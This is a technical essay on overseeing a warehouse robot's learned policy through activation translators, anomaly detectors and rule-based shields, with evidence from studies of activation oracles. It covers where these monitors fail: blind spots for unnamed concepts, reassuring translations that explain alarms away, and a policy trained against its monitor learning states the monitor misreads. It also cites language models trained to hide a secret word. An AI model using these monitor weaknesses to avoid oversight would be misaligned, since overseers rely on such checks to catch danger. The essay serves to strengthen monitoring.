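The confidence numbers that the oracles wrote were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" after essentially every answer, and Qwen3.6-27B's was on average more confident when it was wrong. In one pair of examples where the secret word was "blue", the oracle wrote 100% after both a right answer and a wrong one, whereas agreement gave them 75% and 10%. So an overseer shouldn't simply ask the translator how sure it is. Asking the same question with fixed labels as the possible answers worked much better. The most likely label was still "very high" almost every time, but its exact probability gave some information about whether the answer was right.

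For free-text answers, agreement was the most reliable method. Its error depends on how random the sampling is, and the best setting differed between oracles. At each oracle's best setting, the errors were 0.057, 0.077, 0.040 and 0.117. Five secret words with known answers were enough to find a setting nearly as good.

Forced choice did best overall. It named the right word 53% to 65% of the time, compared with 22% to 43% for an ordinary free-text answer. The more confident half of its answers were right at least 90% of the time on every oracle. Agreement at its best settings had a slightly lower worst-case error (0.117 against 0.131), but it was much less accurate.

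Good calibration on some concepts doesn't guarantee good calibration on others. Torrielli and colleagues also fitted corrections to the confidence scores using ten of the secret words and tested them on the other ten. For Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities, one standard correction left an error of 0.128 on the new words, compared with 0.018 when both halves of the data contained the same words. For Qwen3.6-27B, the error was 0.030 in both cases. An unnamed concept in a robot would differ from the fitted words much more than another common English word does.

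### Why forced choice hides an unnamed concept

Forced choice only works if the right answer is on the list. Suppose the robot's overseer gives the translator three options, and the policy's state is mostly about the shifting load, which isn't one of them:

| Option | Raw probability | After dividing by the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person nearby | 0.0040 | 95% |
| Turning left | 0.0001 | 2% |
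| Low battery | 0.0001 | 2% |

The raw probabilities add up to 0.0042, so the translator gave more than 99.5% of its probability to text that isn't on the list. Dividing by the total removes this information, and the overseer reads "person nearby, 95%". The 95% only means that "person nearby" fits better than two other options that hardly fit at all.

This doesn't contradict the results above, because Torrielli and colleagues always kept the true word on the list. They describe the case with no list and no labelled examples as the hardest, and the most important for auditing, since someone looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what it is. For that case they recommend ranking answers by agreement or answer probability and checking the most confident ones by hand. A person can do this in an afternoon, which is too slow for overseeing a robot as it moves down an aisle.

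Treating a very low raw total as a no-match report may be unreliable, because the total can also be low for a concept the translator has words for. Of the oracles' wrong free-text answers, 98% to 100% named none of the 20 words, yet forced choice found the secret word in 32% to 48% of the same cases. A strict threshold on the raw total could discard many good readings, and a loose one could let the 95% through.

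Another remedy is to add "none of these" to the list. If the translator gives that phrase a raw probability of 0.0002, the total becomes 0.0044 and "person nearby" still gets 91%. If the phrase is common and gets 0.05, it ranks first here, but it may also rank first for many states that the translator could have read. Unless the translator is trained to use the phrase, its probability mostly reflects how often people write it rather than whether the state is readable. Comparing that probability with its usual value on familiar states would help somewhat.

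Both remedies are meant for no-match reports. In the aisle, a person really is nearby, so the translator might give that option a raw probability of 0.60. The raw total would then be high and "none of these" would be false, but the overseer would still have no information about the crate.

### When every sample agrees

Checking whether repeated answers agree may help find unnamed concepts without a list. It catches many guesses but also discards many correct answers. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Out of 1,000 states, the overseer would get about 194 answers, 11 of them wrong, and would lose roughly 280 that would have been right. An overseer that stopped the robot whenever agreement fell below the threshold would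 stop it most of the time.

Agreement between samples is a useful check when the translator's errors vary from one sample to the next. But every sample comes from the same translator reading the same state, so if training has taught it to describe that state wrongly, the samples will tend to repeat the mistake. In Case B, where the shifting load produces the same input as a steady load with a person nearby, no amount of sampling would distinguish the two.

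The oracles that became worse at reading the secret word they trained on were sometimes confident in their wrong answers. Bersia and Gaintseva measured how widely each oracle spread its probability at the point where it names the word. The spread shrank sharply for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, although it should have grown if the oracles had merely been unsure. Results for the other models were mixed. In one condition, the oracle trained on the "moon" model gave its top word a probability of 0.85 and "moon" almost no probability, so about 17 of 20 samples would agree on the top word. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the spread alone gives no reliable warning.

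Omissions are even harder to catch with this method. Agreement measures how stable the text is, so if all 20 translations read "carrying a load, nobody near", they agree and are all true, but they can still all leave out the same thing.

### Training a translator to mark what it cannot read

These methods all take an existing translator and try to extract doubt from it. Training one to decline is a more direct approach, and there is some evidence from language models that it could work. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models on questions that included many with no available answer, for example because someone had removed a document needed to work it out. Before the model wrote anything, they compared the strongest candidate for starting an answer with the strongest candidate for starting a phrase such as "I don't know":

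margin = score of the best answering word − score of the best declining word

On average, the margin was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one 81% of the time. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models tended to answer those too. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components. Some in the earlier layers make answering more likely, and others in later layers make it less likely, but often not by enough.

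Amplifying the components that favour declining didn't fix the problem, even by a factor of 1,000. A small network trained to read all of these components did much better, improving the decision to answer or decline by 12.2 percentage points. It also declined answerable questions less often and worked on benchmarks it had not trained on. Activation oracles are language models too, so a similar network might detect when an oracle is about to guess. However, Nguyen's network learned from questions that people had marked as unanswerable. For a robot, engineers would need examples of states marked as unreadable, and they can't collect examples of concepts they don't know about.

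Image classification has the same problem, called open-set recognition. A classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses usually divides 100% of its confidence among those three, so it has to label a photograph of a lorry as one of them. One common remedy is to reject images that lie far from every known class in the classifier's internal states. Another is to train the classifier on varied other images marked as unknown, which helps most when the unfamiliar images it sees later resemble some of these.

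Engineers could adapt this to a translator by withholding concepts. Suppose they have labels for 30 concepts in the warehouse. They teach the translator to name 20 of them. They never give it names for another five, such as a wet floor. Whenever one of these is active, the training text includes "and another active part of the state that I cannot describe". They leave the last five out of the training text and check whether the translator also marks those as parts it cannot describe.

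The check on the last five matters because the translator could pass training by learning to recognise only the five practice directions. Suppose it decides whether to write the marker from a score w · h. Training might set w to the sum of those five directions. The marker would then be a shared name for five things, including a wet floor, and a shifting load would score zero if its direction were at right angles to all five. To generalise, the score would have to depend on something that unfamiliar content has in common, such as how much of the state lies outside the 20 named directions. That quantity is a kind of residual, so a score based on it would still miss the shifting load in Case B.

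Withholding more concepts, and more varied ones, should make the wrong lesson harder to learn. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar for ordinary translation, where an oracle trained on three kinds of task beat one trained on two kinds on most of their measures, though both had 400,000 training examples. But the finished translator can't name any concept withheld for practice, which is a real loss when people have labelled only 30.

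This training should in one respect be easier for a robot than for a language model. A robot's translator doesn't start as a copy of the policy, so leaving a concept out of its labels makes that concept unfamiliar. But the withheld concepts would all be ones people can name, and the translator might learn to recognise unfamiliar human concepts but not the policy's own.

The scoring needs care as well. A common scheme gives 1 point for a right claim, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong claim. If the translator's chance of being right is p, making the claim pays only when:

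p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the translator should make a claim only if the claim is more than 75% likely to be right. This discourages guessing, but the translator loses no points for leaving the crate out. A gap report needs its own score, with points for writing the marker when a withheld concept is active and a penalty for writing it when none is.

Without such a score, descriptions can become vague, as they did when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA had named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the retrained one wrote "likely university setting". That is more honest, but it doesn't identify what is missing. An equally vague translator for a robot might write "some kind of load situation" for every state, and the overseer would soon learn to ignore it.

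*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual NLA objective also does not reward some honest partial reports. Suppose a load can lean left, right, forwards or backwards, that the policy represents these as (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and that all four are equally likely. "Leaning sideways, direction unclear" rules out the last two, but the first two average to (0, 0), as do all four. When states and guesses both have length 1, the lowest expected rebuilding error is 2 − 2‖average‖, which is 2 with or without the description.

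Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the rebuilding model a noisy copy of the state and trains it to remove the noise. Ruling out two of the four possibilities then helps. On three language models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. It could be a better starting point for reports that express uncertainty, although Lek and colleagues did not train it to mark states as unreadable.

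As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tried the full procedure on any activation translator. The closest thing to abstention so far is AVPO, which can decline a question when its reconstructed text doesn't contain the answer. But declining doesn't show whether the state contained something else.

### Checking translations against what the policy does

To find a gap, the overseer needs evidence from outside the translation, and the policy's own actions are the obvious candidate. The overseer could read each translation, predict what the policy will do next, and record how surprising the real action was:

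surprise = −log P(action | translation and everything else the overseer sees)

Suppose the robot approaches a pallet, and the translation reads "carrying a load, nobody near". The overseer assigns 90% probability to hard braking and 10% to gentle slowing. One case of gentle slowing would be little evidence that the translation is incomplete, but suppose the robot slows gently at six of the next eight pallets. If the translations were complete and the overseer's probabilities were right, the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 43,000, treating the approaches as independent. Something is probably missing from the text. The overseer still can't identify what, but engineers could look at the six recordings and notice that the robot was carrying a badly stacked crate in each.

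The surprise could also come from the overseer's poor understanding of robots. A fair test would compare the predictions it makes from the camera and speed log alone with those it makes when it also has the translation. If the translation doesn't improve the predictions, either it adds little or the overseer can't use it.

This comparison has had discouraging results on language models. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a predictor read a transcript and estimated whether a claim about the model's behaviour under changed conditions was true. It could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. Bazzani and Mossing report that these tools did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change behaviour. A translation might add more for a robot, which leaves no written reasoning for an overseer to read, but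 no published work appears to have tested this on a robot policy.

Successful predictions don't prove that a translation is true, either. Lek and colleagues gave a judge only an NLA's description and asked it to predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. For four publicly released NLAs, the judge scored 65% to 84% on a measure that weights the three outcomes equally. Yet 76% to 93% of the claims in those NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true of the model's internal state, which the text can't confirm or rule out, but many were plainly invented.

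A translator that wrote "the floor is wet" for every shifting load would pass this check too. The overseer would correctly expect the robot to slow gently, but it might wrongly decide that braking is safe once the robot reaches a dry patch.

Still, checking behaviour can reveal small but decisive gaps that are not apparent from a good reconstruction score. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that reconstructing a language model's activations more accurately did not necessarily reconstruct its behaviour more accurately.

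The check works best when an unnamed concept affects many minor actions before it affects a dangerous one. If the robot takes corners more slowly all morning whenever a crate is badly stacked, the overseer has hours to notice. Engineers could also run the check in a simulator before the robot enters the warehouse, if the simulated crates can slide. The check comes too late if the concept changes nothing until a single harmful command, because the overseer sees no unexpected behavior before the accident.

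An overseer can also lose evidence by intervening. If it orders a stop as soon as it reads "person nearby", it never observes that the policy was going to slow gently. It could avoid this by comparing its prediction with the policy's proposed command before the robot carries it out. In the aisle, the overseer would predict hard braking, but the policy would propose slowing gently with a person ahead. This mismatch could mean that the policy is malfunctioning, in which case the overseer should stop the robot at once, or that the translation has left something out, in which case stopping could bring the crate down on the person. The overseer would have little reason to favour either explanation without a record of similar mismatches with similar loads.

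## Is the overseer then anything more than an anomaly detector?

An overseer whose translation has failed has no more information about the policy's state than an anomaly detector does, and a detector measures only how unusual a state is, not what it means. The overseer can still make better use of an alarm, because it can look at the scene, choose a response and explain to a person why it stepped in. But it could also do worse than the detector alone if it trusts a fluent but wrong translation and ignores a correct alarm.

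### Measuring how strange a state is

An anomaly detector needs recordings of normal runs but no labels for concepts. In the simplest version, engineers note the lowest and highest value that each activation reached in those runs, and the detector counts how many activations now fall outside their range. This misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Mahalanobis distance catches many of them:

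D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average normal state, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions along which the activations normally vary little.

This weighting matters for the state (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), where a shift signal of 0.1 made up 1.2% of the state but determined what the robot did. Suppose the load direction averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the shift direction averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. If they vary independently, the load adds (0.45 / 0.45)² = 1 to D² and the shift adds (0.1 / 0.02)² = 25, so the detector responds strongly to the shift even though it barely affects a reconstruction score.

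A single average works badly when normal states form separate groups, such as loaded and unloaded. A density model learns how common each kind of state is. A nearest-neighbour detector compares the new state with the most similar recorded ones. It could flag Case B if that combination is rare and the detector compares the raw numbers, not just their direction.

Engineers then choose a threshold, for instance the score that 99% of normal steps stay below. Conformal prediction is a more careful method that sets the threshold so that a new successful run will stay below it from start to finish with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee holds only if the new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

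### Results from robots

These detectors work on real robots, though how well they work depends heavily on the task. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) computed Mahalanobis distance on the final-layer activations of two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and X-VLA. Both models turn random noise into a planned sequence of movements, so the researchers fixed the noise for the detector to make the distance depend only on what the robot observed. They measured the distance separately for each movement in the plan and used the largest. The detector needed no recordings of failures.

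They tested it on six physical tasks, with about 80 runs each. Their measure, roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over possible thresholds, ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 for π0.5 and from 0.78 to 1.00 for X-VLA. The distance tended to work well when a robot kept repeating a failed action, and less well when its movements became jerky. A second detector, which checks whether each new plan agrees with the previous one, did better on jerky movements. Running both added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

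Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, instead trained a small network on internal states from both successful and failed runs. They had noticed that one policy's states gathered in the same region when it was failing, whatever the task. Their network learns to recognize failure, so it is more than an anomaly detector, but it still outputs a single number with no explanation.

The researchers held back some tasks to test whether this knowledge carried over to new ones. Averaged over four simulated settings, one version of the network gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time on the new tasks, compared with 67% for Mahalanobis distance. It also did best on a physical robot, where they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. Some of its alarms came late, including one raised after an object had slipped from the gripper.

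Other researchers have also found that Mahalanobis distance does worse on new tasks. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested it on OpenVLA, an open-source robot policy, and Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on π0.5. All the results below come from simulation. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Study | Measure | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gu and colleagues | Failed run ranked above successful run | 0.80 | 0.67 |
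| Park and colleagues | Average accuracy on failures and successes | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Disturbed run ranked above normal run | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The drop is unsurprising, because everything about a new task is somewhat unfamiliar. Gu and colleagues argue that treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure is too strict for a robot that is supposed to take on new work. (Their version of the distance also used failed runs, subtracting the distance to failed states from the distance to successful ones, so it isn't a pure measure of strangeness.)

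Bhardwaj and colleagues tried an alarm that compares their probe's reading of task progress with the time elapsed, and goes off when progress stalls. It doesn't measure strangeness. They disturbed the camera images with noise, blur, colour shifts or obstructions, and tested each detector on kinds of disturbance it had not trained on. The progress alarm ranked a disturbed run above a normal one 96% of the time, compared with 89% for the better of two SAFE detectors. It is attractive here because it needs a name only for what should be happening, not for the hazard. It would be little help with the crate, though, because the robot makes normal progress until the crate falls.

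Thresholds are also a problem. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) found that SAFE's thresholds became unreliable when lighting, clutter or instructions differed from those in the calibration runs. Adding deliberately altered runs to training and calibration helped. For one policy on a physical robot, it raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, from 0.41 to 0.54. But a detector that flagged every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. The 0.41 and 0.54 are averages over nine alarm settings, some probably poor, so a well-chosen setting might do better.

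### What an alarm without a meaning is worth

Real warehouses have far fewer failures than these tests. Suppose that 100 of a robot's next 1,000,000 steps are dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of dangerous steps and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 / 10,094 = 0.94%

At ten steps a second, that is an alarm about every ten seconds for 28 hours, and more than 99% of the alarms are false. To make half of them real without missing more dangers, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one step in 10,500.

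Neighbouring steps have similar states, so real alarms come in bursts, and it may be fairer to count whole runs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results of this kind. In simulation, its monitor on π0.5 caught 99% of failed runs and gave false alarms on 3% of successful ones. The test had 77 failures and 88 successes, so there were about 76 true alarms and 3 false ones. But if only one run in 1,000 failed, 100,000 runs would produce 99 true alarms and 2,997 false ones, so about 3% of the alarms would be true.

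An alarm that is right 1% of the time is still very informative. In the step-by-step example, it raises the estimated chance of danger from 0.01% to 0.94%, which is 94 times higher. That is a good reason to slow down a little or take another look, but a poor reason for an emergency stop, especially when stopping could topple a crate.

### Dangers that look normal

Many unusual states are harmless, such as those caused by a newly painted floor. Dangerous states can also look normal to the detector, especially when the policy handles them well. This second problem is worse for unnamed concepts, because a policy may have used such a concept since its training. Suppose 5% of the steps in the normal recordings involve a load that would shift under hard braking, and the policy slows gently each time, so the runs succeed. A threshold that flags 1% of all recorded steps can flag at most a fifth of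 the steps with such a load, even if it flags nothing else.

The detector may therefore give no alarm in the aisle, where the policy has the crate under control and the danger comes from the overseer's order to stop. A detector trained on recorded failures has the same weakness if none of them were caused by an overseer's stop. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their method. It can miss failures where both the internal state and the actions look consistent, such as when a robot confidently ignores its instructions.

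### What the language model still adds

Raising the alarm is probably not the overseer's best use. Park and colleagues' detector, which reads the policy's internal state, was 13.1% more accurate and more than 2,000 times faster than a monitor based on a vision-language model. Speed matters because a correct safety decision can be useless if it arrives too late, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes.

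A language model is more useful after an anomaly has been detected. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design in which a small, fast model compares a robot's surroundings with those from its earlier normal operation. If it finds nothing similar, a larger language model judges whether the anomaly is dangerous. The detector reads descriptions of the surroundings, not the policy's internal state, so it would work the same way whatever the policy had learned.

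They tested the larger model on written scenarios about an air taxi. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering, it called for a safety response to 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. Applied to the earlier example, those rates would leave about 85 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, raising the share of real alarms from under 1% to about 8%. The overseer would also dismiss 10 of the 95 true alarms. Current models would probably do better, but this calculation assumes that the overseer's information about the scene is correct and includes whatever is dangerous.

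The warehouse overseer could use the same kind of judgement without any translation of h. The camera shows a tall crate, the work order lists hand-stacked goods, and a person is approaching. From general knowledge, the overseer could infer that hard braking might tip the load. It could sound a horn, steer the robot wide, slow it gently or ask somebody to check the crate. It still wouldn't know that this crate is about to shift, but it might avoid the worst response.

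A language model can also detect problems that other monitors miss. The Sentinel system in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a check for erratic actions with a vision-language model that monitors video for stalled progress. If the policy's actions look steady but it makes no progress, only the video monitor would detect the problem.

The overseer's explanations are a weaker argument that it is more than an anomaly detector. Ahmed and colleagues split the policy's internal state into features and named those that reliably matched a concept on a fixed list, such as the gripper closing. When their monitor raised an alarm, a language model wrote a diagnosis from the record of named features. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of its answers about what had happened matched that record. But it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, while a simple rule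 applied to the same record got 16. The researchers blame the list, which didn't cover the stages of the task that distinguish one failure from another. A newer language model might write better diagnoses, but it couldn't recover distinctions missing from the record.

### Could the translation talk the overseer out of an alarm?

An overseer can't tell from the alarm why a state is unusual, but it can find a reason that sounds plausible in the translation. One that reads "carrying a secure load, slowing for a corner" has a harmless explanation for almost any unusual state. No published work appears to measure how often a wrong translation leads an overseer to dismiss a true alarm.

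The closest evidence comes from the air-taxi test, in which GPT-4 dismissed 11% of the dangerous anomalies when it reasoned first and 35% when it answered immediately, even though its descriptions of them were accurate. Wrong descriptions would presumably make it dismiss more, but nobody knows how many more.

Letting a model cancel alarms can still help when it has good evidence. The FIDeL system in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) finds anomalies in camera images, then uses a vision-language model to separate harmless ones from failures. The system improved failure-detection accuracy by about 17% over existing methods. Its vision-language model works from the robot's observations, though, not from a translation that may have left out the hazard.

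How far should a reassuring translation lower the overseer's estimate? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds of danger after reading = odds before × P(text | danger) / P(text | no danger)

For a hazard outside the translator's vocabulary, such as the shifting load, the two probabilities are equal, so the text should change nothing. But the overseer hasn't identified the hazard that set off the alarm, so it has to average over the possibilities.

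Suppose the translator can name half of the real dangers behind alarms and names those 90% of the time, but never mentions the other half. Reassuring text then follows 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 55% of true alarms. If it also follows 95% of false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 0.55 / 0.95 = 0.58, and reassuring text lowers the chance of danger from 0.94% to about 0.55%. An overseer that assumed the translator could name every danger would use 0.1 / 0.95 and conclude that the chance was 0.1%. It would underestimate the danger more than fivefold, and the text would give no sign of the error.

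In practice, nobody can know what share of dangers lies outside the translator's vocabulary, so operators can't tell how much the translation should discount an alarm. This seems to me the main reason not to let the translation cancel one.

### Rules that don't depend on the policy's concepts

Shields and runtime verification avoid the problem by ignoring what the policy thinks. A shield blocks any action that would break a rule stated in advance, and runtime verification checks the running system against a formal specification. For the warehouse robot, a rule might be:

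if the load is taller than 1.5 m, braking must not exceed 1 m/s²

This rule would prevent the accident in the aisle if it also applied to the overseer's stop order. It needs a height sensor and a limit on the brakes but no access to h, so a concept the translator cannot name doesn't affect it. But somebody had to think of tall loads beforehand, and the rule still wouldn't cover a low load of half-full drums.

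Rules can also conflict. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs about 1.1 m to stop at the gentle braking limit for tall loads, but less than 0.4 m if it brakes at 3 m/s². If a person steps out 0.8 m ahead, the robot can't stop in time without breaking that limit. Engineers could fix this with a lower speed limit for tall loads near blind corners, but again only if they foresee the situation.

The planner that Sinha and colleagues built for a delivery drone works much like a shield. It keeps the drone within set physical limits and always keeps at least one escape route available, whatever the language model decides. The researchers proved this assuming that a safe plan exists at the start and that the drone moves as the planner's model predicts. While the language model reasons, the drone typically slows down to keep its escape routes available. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached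 the landing area that the language model chose, while an earlier planner that ignored the reasoning delay succeeded 23% of the time. But a drone can obey every physical limit while landing on burning debris, so the researchers still needed a language model to judge the scene.

Other checks compare the robot's sensors with each other. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a system that tests whether motion in the camera image matches the robot's joint positions and recent commands. When researchers replaced the live image with a frozen one, the system brought the robot to a controlled stop in every trial. This would protect against a policy that relies on a stale image, but a crate that hasn't moved yet creates no mismatch.

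### Who gets the last word?

These monitors have different weaknesses, so a sensible design would use several and restrict what the translation can override. Nobody appears to have tested such a combination with a learned translator on a robot.

The shield would check every command, including the overseer's. Stopping can be unsafe, as the aisle example shows, though many designs assume it is always safe.

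The alarm would read the raw internal state, not the translation or a list of named concepts. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the risk of relying on a list. The system expresses a robot policy's state as a mixture of known concepts, adds up the harmful ones and weakens the strongest if the total is too high. It cut the success rate of attacks by over 70%. But it leaves anything the list doesn't cover unchanged, so an unnamed danger would not trigger the system or be weakened by it.

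Named features can make a good additional alarm. Ahmed and colleagues compared a monitor that used named features with one that used the full internal state, and the two did about equally well in simulation on OpenVLA and π0.5. The failures in that comparison came from ordinary handling tasks, which the named concepts may have covered well enough. The size of the residual could serve as another alarm score, but neither alarm should replace the detector that runs on the raw state.

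An alarm would first trigger a mild response that is safe for many kinds of hazard, such as gradual slowing, without waiting for the language model. The overseer would then examine the scene and choose what to do next. The translation could make the overseer more cautious, for example by mentioning a person the camera had missed, but it could not clear the alarm.

Something else has to be able to clear the alarm, or the robot would hardly move. The overseer should look for evidence that explains the alarm, such as a smear on the lens, and check that the score returns to normal after somebody wipes it off. A direct test of the load, such as a tilt sensor or a person's inspection, could also settle whether the danger is real. A camera view that shows no danger isn't enough, because the policy may be responding to a vibration that no camera can show.

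The main drawback is lost time. If each of the 9,999 false alarms delayed the robot by two seconds, it would lose about five and a half hours out of 28. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would lose about 33 minutes, which many operators might accept, but the stricter threshold would also miss more real dangers. How many more depends on the robot. An operator under pressure to move crates will also be tempted to use the translation to dismiss alarms after all.

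## Can the translator keep up with a policy that goes on learning?

A fixed translator can stay useful after light retraining of the policy, but it doesn't gain words for anything the policy learns later. People have to add those. They could probably add a word for something like a shifting load within weeks, but a concept that nobody understands could take years. The measurements below come from language models and chess engines, not from a robot with a learned translator.

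### Two ways to fall behind

Suppose the robot's policy had not yet learned the shift direction when the engineers built its translator. The operators then train the policy for another month on recordings in which crates slid, and s begins to signal loads that will shift. The translator's old sentences are still true, but they now omit the policy's prediction that a load will shift.

An old direction can also change its meaning. Suppose the warehouse buys automated carts, and after further training the policy uses the person direction for anything that moves. The translator still writes "person nearby" when only a cart is there. Or the policy may move its signal for people to a different direction, so the translator writes "nobody near" when somebody is standing in the aisle.

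The two problems leave different signs:

| Check | The policy added a concept | An old direction changed its meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay old labelled recordings through the new policy and translate | Translations still match the labels | Some translations are now wrong |
| Compare the text with the camera feed | Usually no conflict | Conflicts wherever the old word is wrong |
| Measure the residual | May grow when the new concept is active | May stay the same |
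| Predict the policy's actions from the text | Worse in one kind of situation | Worse wherever the old word appears |

The first check takes the least work, because a label such as "person nearby" stays correct however much the policy changes. But it can't detect a concept the policy has added, so engineers who ran only this check would approve a translator that had just developed a blind spot. Training a policy against its own monitor can speed up both problems, since it rewards the policy for states that the monitor misreads.

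### Old detectors on an updated model

Changes of meaning seem to be common after fine-tuning. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear detectors to two language models to detect four things, including harmful requests and personal information. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and ran the original detectors on the updated models' internal states, scoring each detector by the chance that it ranked a positive example above a negative one.

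After fine-tuning, the score fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of the tests, depending on the type of fine-tuning. It fell below 0.70, a level Duan counted as unusable, in about one test in seven. Quantization, which stores the same weights less precisely, caused a drop of 0.05 in only about 2% of tests and made no detector unusable.

The damage depended heavily on the detector's subject. Detectors for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for detectors of requests that the model would refuse. Some of the fine-tuning was about handling personal information, so it may have disturbed what those detectors read. But training on refusals did little harm to the refusal detectors. Engineers therefore can't assume that a detector is safe because the new training was about something else.

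When Duan fitted new detectors to the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost score, so most of the information was still there but in a different direction. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a linear map A that turns each new state h into the matching old one, and applies the old detector to A · h. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost score or got back above 0.70.

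The repair suits a robot because engineers can replay stored sensor recordings through both versions of the controller. Suppose a recording with a person nearby used to give the state (0, 0.9, 0) and now gives (0, 0.3, 0.85). The translator mentions a person only when the second number is above 0.5, so it no longer mentions this one. The map turns the new state back into (0, 0.9, 0), and the translator mentions the person again.

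The same repair could hide an added concept. Suppose no signal has moved, but the old policy gave (0.9, 0, 0) for every crate, while the new one gives (0.9, 0, 0.8) for crates that will shift. A map trained to reproduce the old states would turn the new state back into (0.9, 0, 0), removing the shift signal before the translator reads it. Engineers who use this repair should keep the new policy's unmapped states for the anomaly detector and for any search for new concepts.

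### A full translator on an updated model

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unchanged NLA can read fine-tuned copies of its model. They used released NLAs for four language models and 20 copies of each model, all trained to hide a secret word.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose by 0.08 to 0.12 for the secret-word copies. On two Gemma models, it rose slightly for neutral prompts and didn't change significantly for prompts about the secret. On the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.06 to 0.10 for neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 for prompts about the secret. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

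The rise in FVE on Qwen2.5-7B shows why it is a poor test for added concepts. Each copy had learned a secret that the NLA had never trained on, yet the score improved. Engineers who watched only FVE would have concluded that the translator suited the changed model better than it suited the original.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest a cheap check before anyone reuses an NLA. It measures how far the update moved the state for the same input, after rescaling all states to the same length:

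shift = ‖h_new − h_old‖² / (average of ‖h_old − average old state‖²)

A value of 0 means the state didn't move, and 1 means it moved about as far as neutral prompts usually differ from one another. On prompts about the secret, the typical shift was 0.72 for Llama, which lost the most FVE, but it was also 0.52 for the larger Gemma model, which lost only 0.045. A large shift is therefore a reason to test the translator, but it doesn't by itself show that the translator has failed.

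### Describing the difference between two versions

Engineers can also ask what changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the same input through both versions of a model, subtracted one state from the other, and gave the result to the NLA:

Δ = h_new − h_old

An NLA trains on whole states, so it might have produced nonsense when given a difference between states. The researchers first tested it on word analogies, such as the state for "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative position, the descriptions contained the expected word (here, "queen") 80 to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word.

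They then described the differences between the secret-word models and the originals, using 20 prompts unrelated to the secret. The NLA named the secret word for most of the models. It did best on the fixed text that comes before the user's prompt, so an auditor wouldn't need to know what to ask. A robot controller has no obvious equivalent of that text, but engineers could at least compare the two versions of the controller on ordinary recordings.

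The method did less well on a broader change. Three models had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, which can make a model behave badly in general. A language model read the descriptions and guessed what the training had done, and a grader scored each guess from 1 to 5. Guesses based on NLA descriptions averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle and 3.55 for an earlier method that combines simpler tools. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA descriptions tended to begin with the style of the text, such as a blog article, and mention the subject in passing, so the language model treated the style as the main finding.

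Further training on differences helped the NLA name the secret word. The researchers rewarded it for doing so in six models and tested it on seven others. The share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for the smaller Gemma model. The Qwen NLA also became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something, by 9 percentage points on average, so training a translator to report one thing can make it report another less often.

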